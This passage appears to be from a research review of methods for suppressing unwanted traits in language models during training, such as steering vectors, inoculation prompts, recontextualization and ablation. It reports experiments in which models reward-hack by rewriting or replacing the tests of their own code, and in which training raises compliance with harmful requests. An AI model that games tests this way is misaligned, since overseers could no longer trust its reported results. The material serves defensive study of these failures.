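Training on hallucinated answers made the models comply with harmful requests far more often than training on sycophantic answers did. Without steering, the HarmBench success rates were 61% versus 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 72% versus 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 91% versus 48% for Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination steering sharply lowered the rate in all three models. At a strength of 3, the rate fell to 22.0% in Llama and 6.3% in the larger Qwen model. The vector probably includes a general readiness to answer, which the data also taught. If so, the method had its intended effect, but on a trait it wasn't meant to target.

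The improvement varied by model and benchmark. In Llama, the rate fell to a minimum of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose again. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, compliance levelled off at 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one, while compliance on the other two benchmarks approached zero.

Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which sometimes went in the wrong direction.

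| Model | HarmBench success | Compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% to 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48%, unchanged | 42% to 59% |

In Llama, the HarmBench rate rose by 3.7 points, a relative increase of almost half, while sycophancy fell sharply. MMLU varied by no more than 2.1 points within any sweep of strengths, so a trainer who checked only general knowledge and the target trait would have judged this run a success. But these are single runs, and the HarmBench rise could be chance. The 17-point rise on XSTest in the larger Qwen model is harder to dismiss, although the researchers hadn't tuned the steering layer for that model.

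None of the explanations predicts the direction of these side effects from the name of the trait. Signal reversal does suggest measuring the training signal along a refusal direction as well as the trait direction before training, which takes little compute. If adding the sycophancy vector makes the signal push against refusal, training may weaken refusal. This measurement has missed large differences in protection in the past, so it couldn't replace safety benchmarks after training.

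### Why reinforcement learning is different

In supervised fine-tuning, adding a vector or prompt to the model doesn't change the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers, so the vector or prompt changes the data as well as the update.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model either cheats, with probability p, or answers honestly, and cheating earns Δ more reward. Let θ be the log-odds of cheating, ln(p/(1 − p)). A supervised example that shows cheating pushes θ up in proportion to

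1 − p

The basic update in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, pushes it up on average in proportion to

p(1 − p)Δ

The extra factor p appears because a model can't earn reward for something it never tries. Suppose an inoculation prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.5. The supervised push falls from 0.99 to 0.5, as explaining away requires. With Δ = 1, the push in reinforcement learning rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, about 25 times as much. It becomes small again only when the model cheats in nearly every answer, returning to 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

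Overshoot also disappears when reinforcement learning rewards cheating, because the reward doesn't set a level for the trait as supervised data do. In supervised training, a strong vector can push the model past that level, which reverses the error and makes training reduce the trait. A reward for cheating keeps favouring it however much the vector supplies, unless the vector is so strong that it spoils the answers. Signal reversal therefore predicts that preventative steering should be much less effective at removing an existing cheating habit in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Steering a model that already cheats, while continuing the same training, would test this.

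Riché and colleagues list this effect on exploration among the drawbacks of inoculation prompting, and credit MacDiarmid and colleagues and Azarbal and colleagues with raising it. It matters most for cheats that the model would rarely find by itself. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), ariaw, Engels and Nanda gave Qwen3-4B coding problems with a flaw that let the model replace the function that tests its solution. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Training compared answers to the same problem in groups of 16, so at that rate about one group in 70 would contain an attempt. A prompt that asks for the cheat would put an attempt in most groups from the first step.

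### Inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' production environments, inoculation prompts greatly reduced the misalignment that followed from reward hacking, but the models still learned to hack. This fits the example above, in which a prompt does not stop the rewarded behaviour. The prompts seem to have limited what else the models learned from hacking.

It is unclear whether a cue could still bring out some of that misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* tried to approximate production conditions in its experiments with self-written answers and with written reasoning, and some misalignment still returned when the prompt was present. But these experiments used no rewards, so they show a risk without establishing that MacDiarmid and colleagues' models have this problem.

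Inoculation prompting has mixed results at preventing the hacking itself. In ariaw, Engels and Nanda's coding environment, Qwen3-4B hacked on about 79% of test problems after 200 training steps without a defence. They chose inoculation prompts that presented hacking as acceptable and made the original model hack more. Some inoculated models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, but others had almost completely learned to hack. The prompt that protected best also described the loophole, and it reduced coding performance the most. The researchers see no conflict with the production result, because they measured hacking, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the spread of misalignment.

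*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much cleaner separation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of cases with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. The paper attributes this to prompt-dependent behaviour, which conditional learning predicts. But the prompt might have produced so much hacking from the start that training changed the weights very little. Measuring the hacking rate with the prompt before any training would help decide between these explanations.

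Recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), treats the writing of answers and the update separately. According to Riché and colleagues' description, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and the trainer then updates the model as if the prompt had encouraged it. Let a be the probability of cheating while the model writes. If the trainer measures each reward against the average of the sampled answers, the push on θ in the example becomes

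a(1 − a)Δ

The prompt used at the update no longer affects the size of the push. With a = 0.01, the push stays at 0.0099Δ even if the encouraging prompt would have produced cheating half the time. The encouraging prompt can still affect where the model applies what it learns, because the remaining cheating appears in training as something the user asked for.

Kohonen, who worked on the inoculation adapters with Riché, argues that inoculation is suited to preventing unwanted generalisation, but that trainers shouldn't use it against reward hacking. For reinforcement learning on the most capable models, he prefers combining recontextualization with steering exploration. The evidence so far supports this distinction, though *Countdown-Code* suggests that inoculation sometimes works against hacking.

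### Ablation in reinforcement learning

Ablation does not have the same exploration problem, since it should make the unwanted behaviour rarer in the sampled answers. But reinforcement learning gives the model more freedom to find another way to produce that behaviour, because the model is not limited to a fixed set of answers.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested a form of ablation on two small models that could rewrite the tests for their own code. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. One sentence in each pair described an illegitimate shortcut. The direction tracked hacking closely during training. They deleted any positive component along it while the models wrote their training answers, which reduced the final hacking rate from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama-3.2-3B.

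Wu and Tang attribute the weak result to rerouting, meaning that the weights could still change in ways that got around the blocked direction. However, they deleted the direction only while the model was generating, so the updates could still use it. CAFT would delete it during the updates too, so their experiment is a poor test of blocking the direction completely.

Their other results suggest that a partial block fails in this setting because a model that rarely earns reward honestly still has an incentive to get around the block. Without a defence, both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and went back to rewriting the tests when honest work earned too little reward. Limiting the number of correct answers that counted toward each update made the cheating return sooner.

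The same direction worked better when Wu and Tang used it to change the reward. For an answer with reward r, let z be its shortcut score relative to the other answers in its group, in standard deviations. If z is positive, the reward becomes

r(1 − ασ(z))

where σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1. With α = 1, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time, but with α = 2 the rate was 24.9%.

The reward values help explain the size of this drop. A successful hack earns 3.5. At z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73, so with α = 1 the hack keeps a reward of 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails its tests. With α = 2 the reward becomes −1.62, so hacking is worse than failing honestly. At this setting, what Wu and Tang call a discount reverses the sign of the reward for every answer with an above-average shortcut score. A strong steering vector has the same effect in supervised training, but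 through the error instead of the reward.

Using the direction this way also preserved more of the model's ability to solve problems honestly. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems without access to the tests, compared with 6.1% when the direction was deleted during generation and 1.2% without a defence. A model trained without the loophole solved 15.2%. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty from a linear classifier on the model's activations likewise kept hacking close to zero in every run.

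*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method closer to BLOCK-EM. It penalises changes in the model's token probabilities relative to a reference model, but only on the prompt. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good as or better than with ordinary training. Steering on the prompt tokens also gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering on the answer tokens. Hacking may therefore depend on a change in how the model represents the task before it starts to answer. If so, intervening only on the answer would be too late.
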